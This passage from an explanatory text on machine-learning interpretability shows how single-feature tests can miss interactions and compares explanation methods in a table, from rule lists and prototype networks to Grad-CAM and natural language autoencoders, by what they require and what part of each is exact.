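An exact test result can still lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "boat" whenever it detects a hull or water. If the photograph contains both, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although the label depends on the two together. Removing both at once would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Kim, Mun and colleagues accept that each result is local and does not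 by itself identify a unique cause.

A post-hoc explanation may or may not be faithful, because "post-hoc" describes only when and how people obtain it. People can misread the prototypes or concepts in a network that explains itself, and someone without access to a model's weights can still learn a small but exact fact about it. The choice between methods depends on what access a user has to the model and which part of the explanation has to be exact.

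| Method | What it requires | New training | What it explains | What is exact | What depends on human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | Data with meaningful features | Yes | Every decision | The whole path from input to answer | Whether the rules are fair or reflect causes |
| Prototype network | Training images | Yes | A class and one image | How the similarities or distances give the score | What a prototype stands for and why the image is close to it |
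| Concept bottleneck | Examples with concept labels | Yes | One decision | How the concept values give the answer | Whether each value means only what its name says |
| B-cos network | Training images | Yes | One image | The score as a weighted sum of pixel values | What the highlighted pixels represent |
| Language model with a concept layer | Text with concept labels | Yes | The score of one token | The score as a sum of concepts and a residual | Whether names fit, and what unnamed concepts mean |
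| Activation maximization | Access to gradients | No | A whole class or unit | The score of the finished image | Which features raise the score and which come from the prior |
| Heatmap such as Grad-CAM | Access to activations and gradients | No | One image | Only the calculation behind the map | What the network uses in the marked region |
| Prototypes added after training | Weights and training images | No | A class and one image | Part scores that add up to the class score | What each part and its share of the remainder mean |
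| Natural language autoencoder | Access to activations | Two additional networks | The activations at one token | Nothing in the description itself | Whether each claim in the description is true |
| Test on an edited input | Permission to run the model | No | One input and one edit | The model's answer to the edited input | What caused the change and whether it happens elsewhere |
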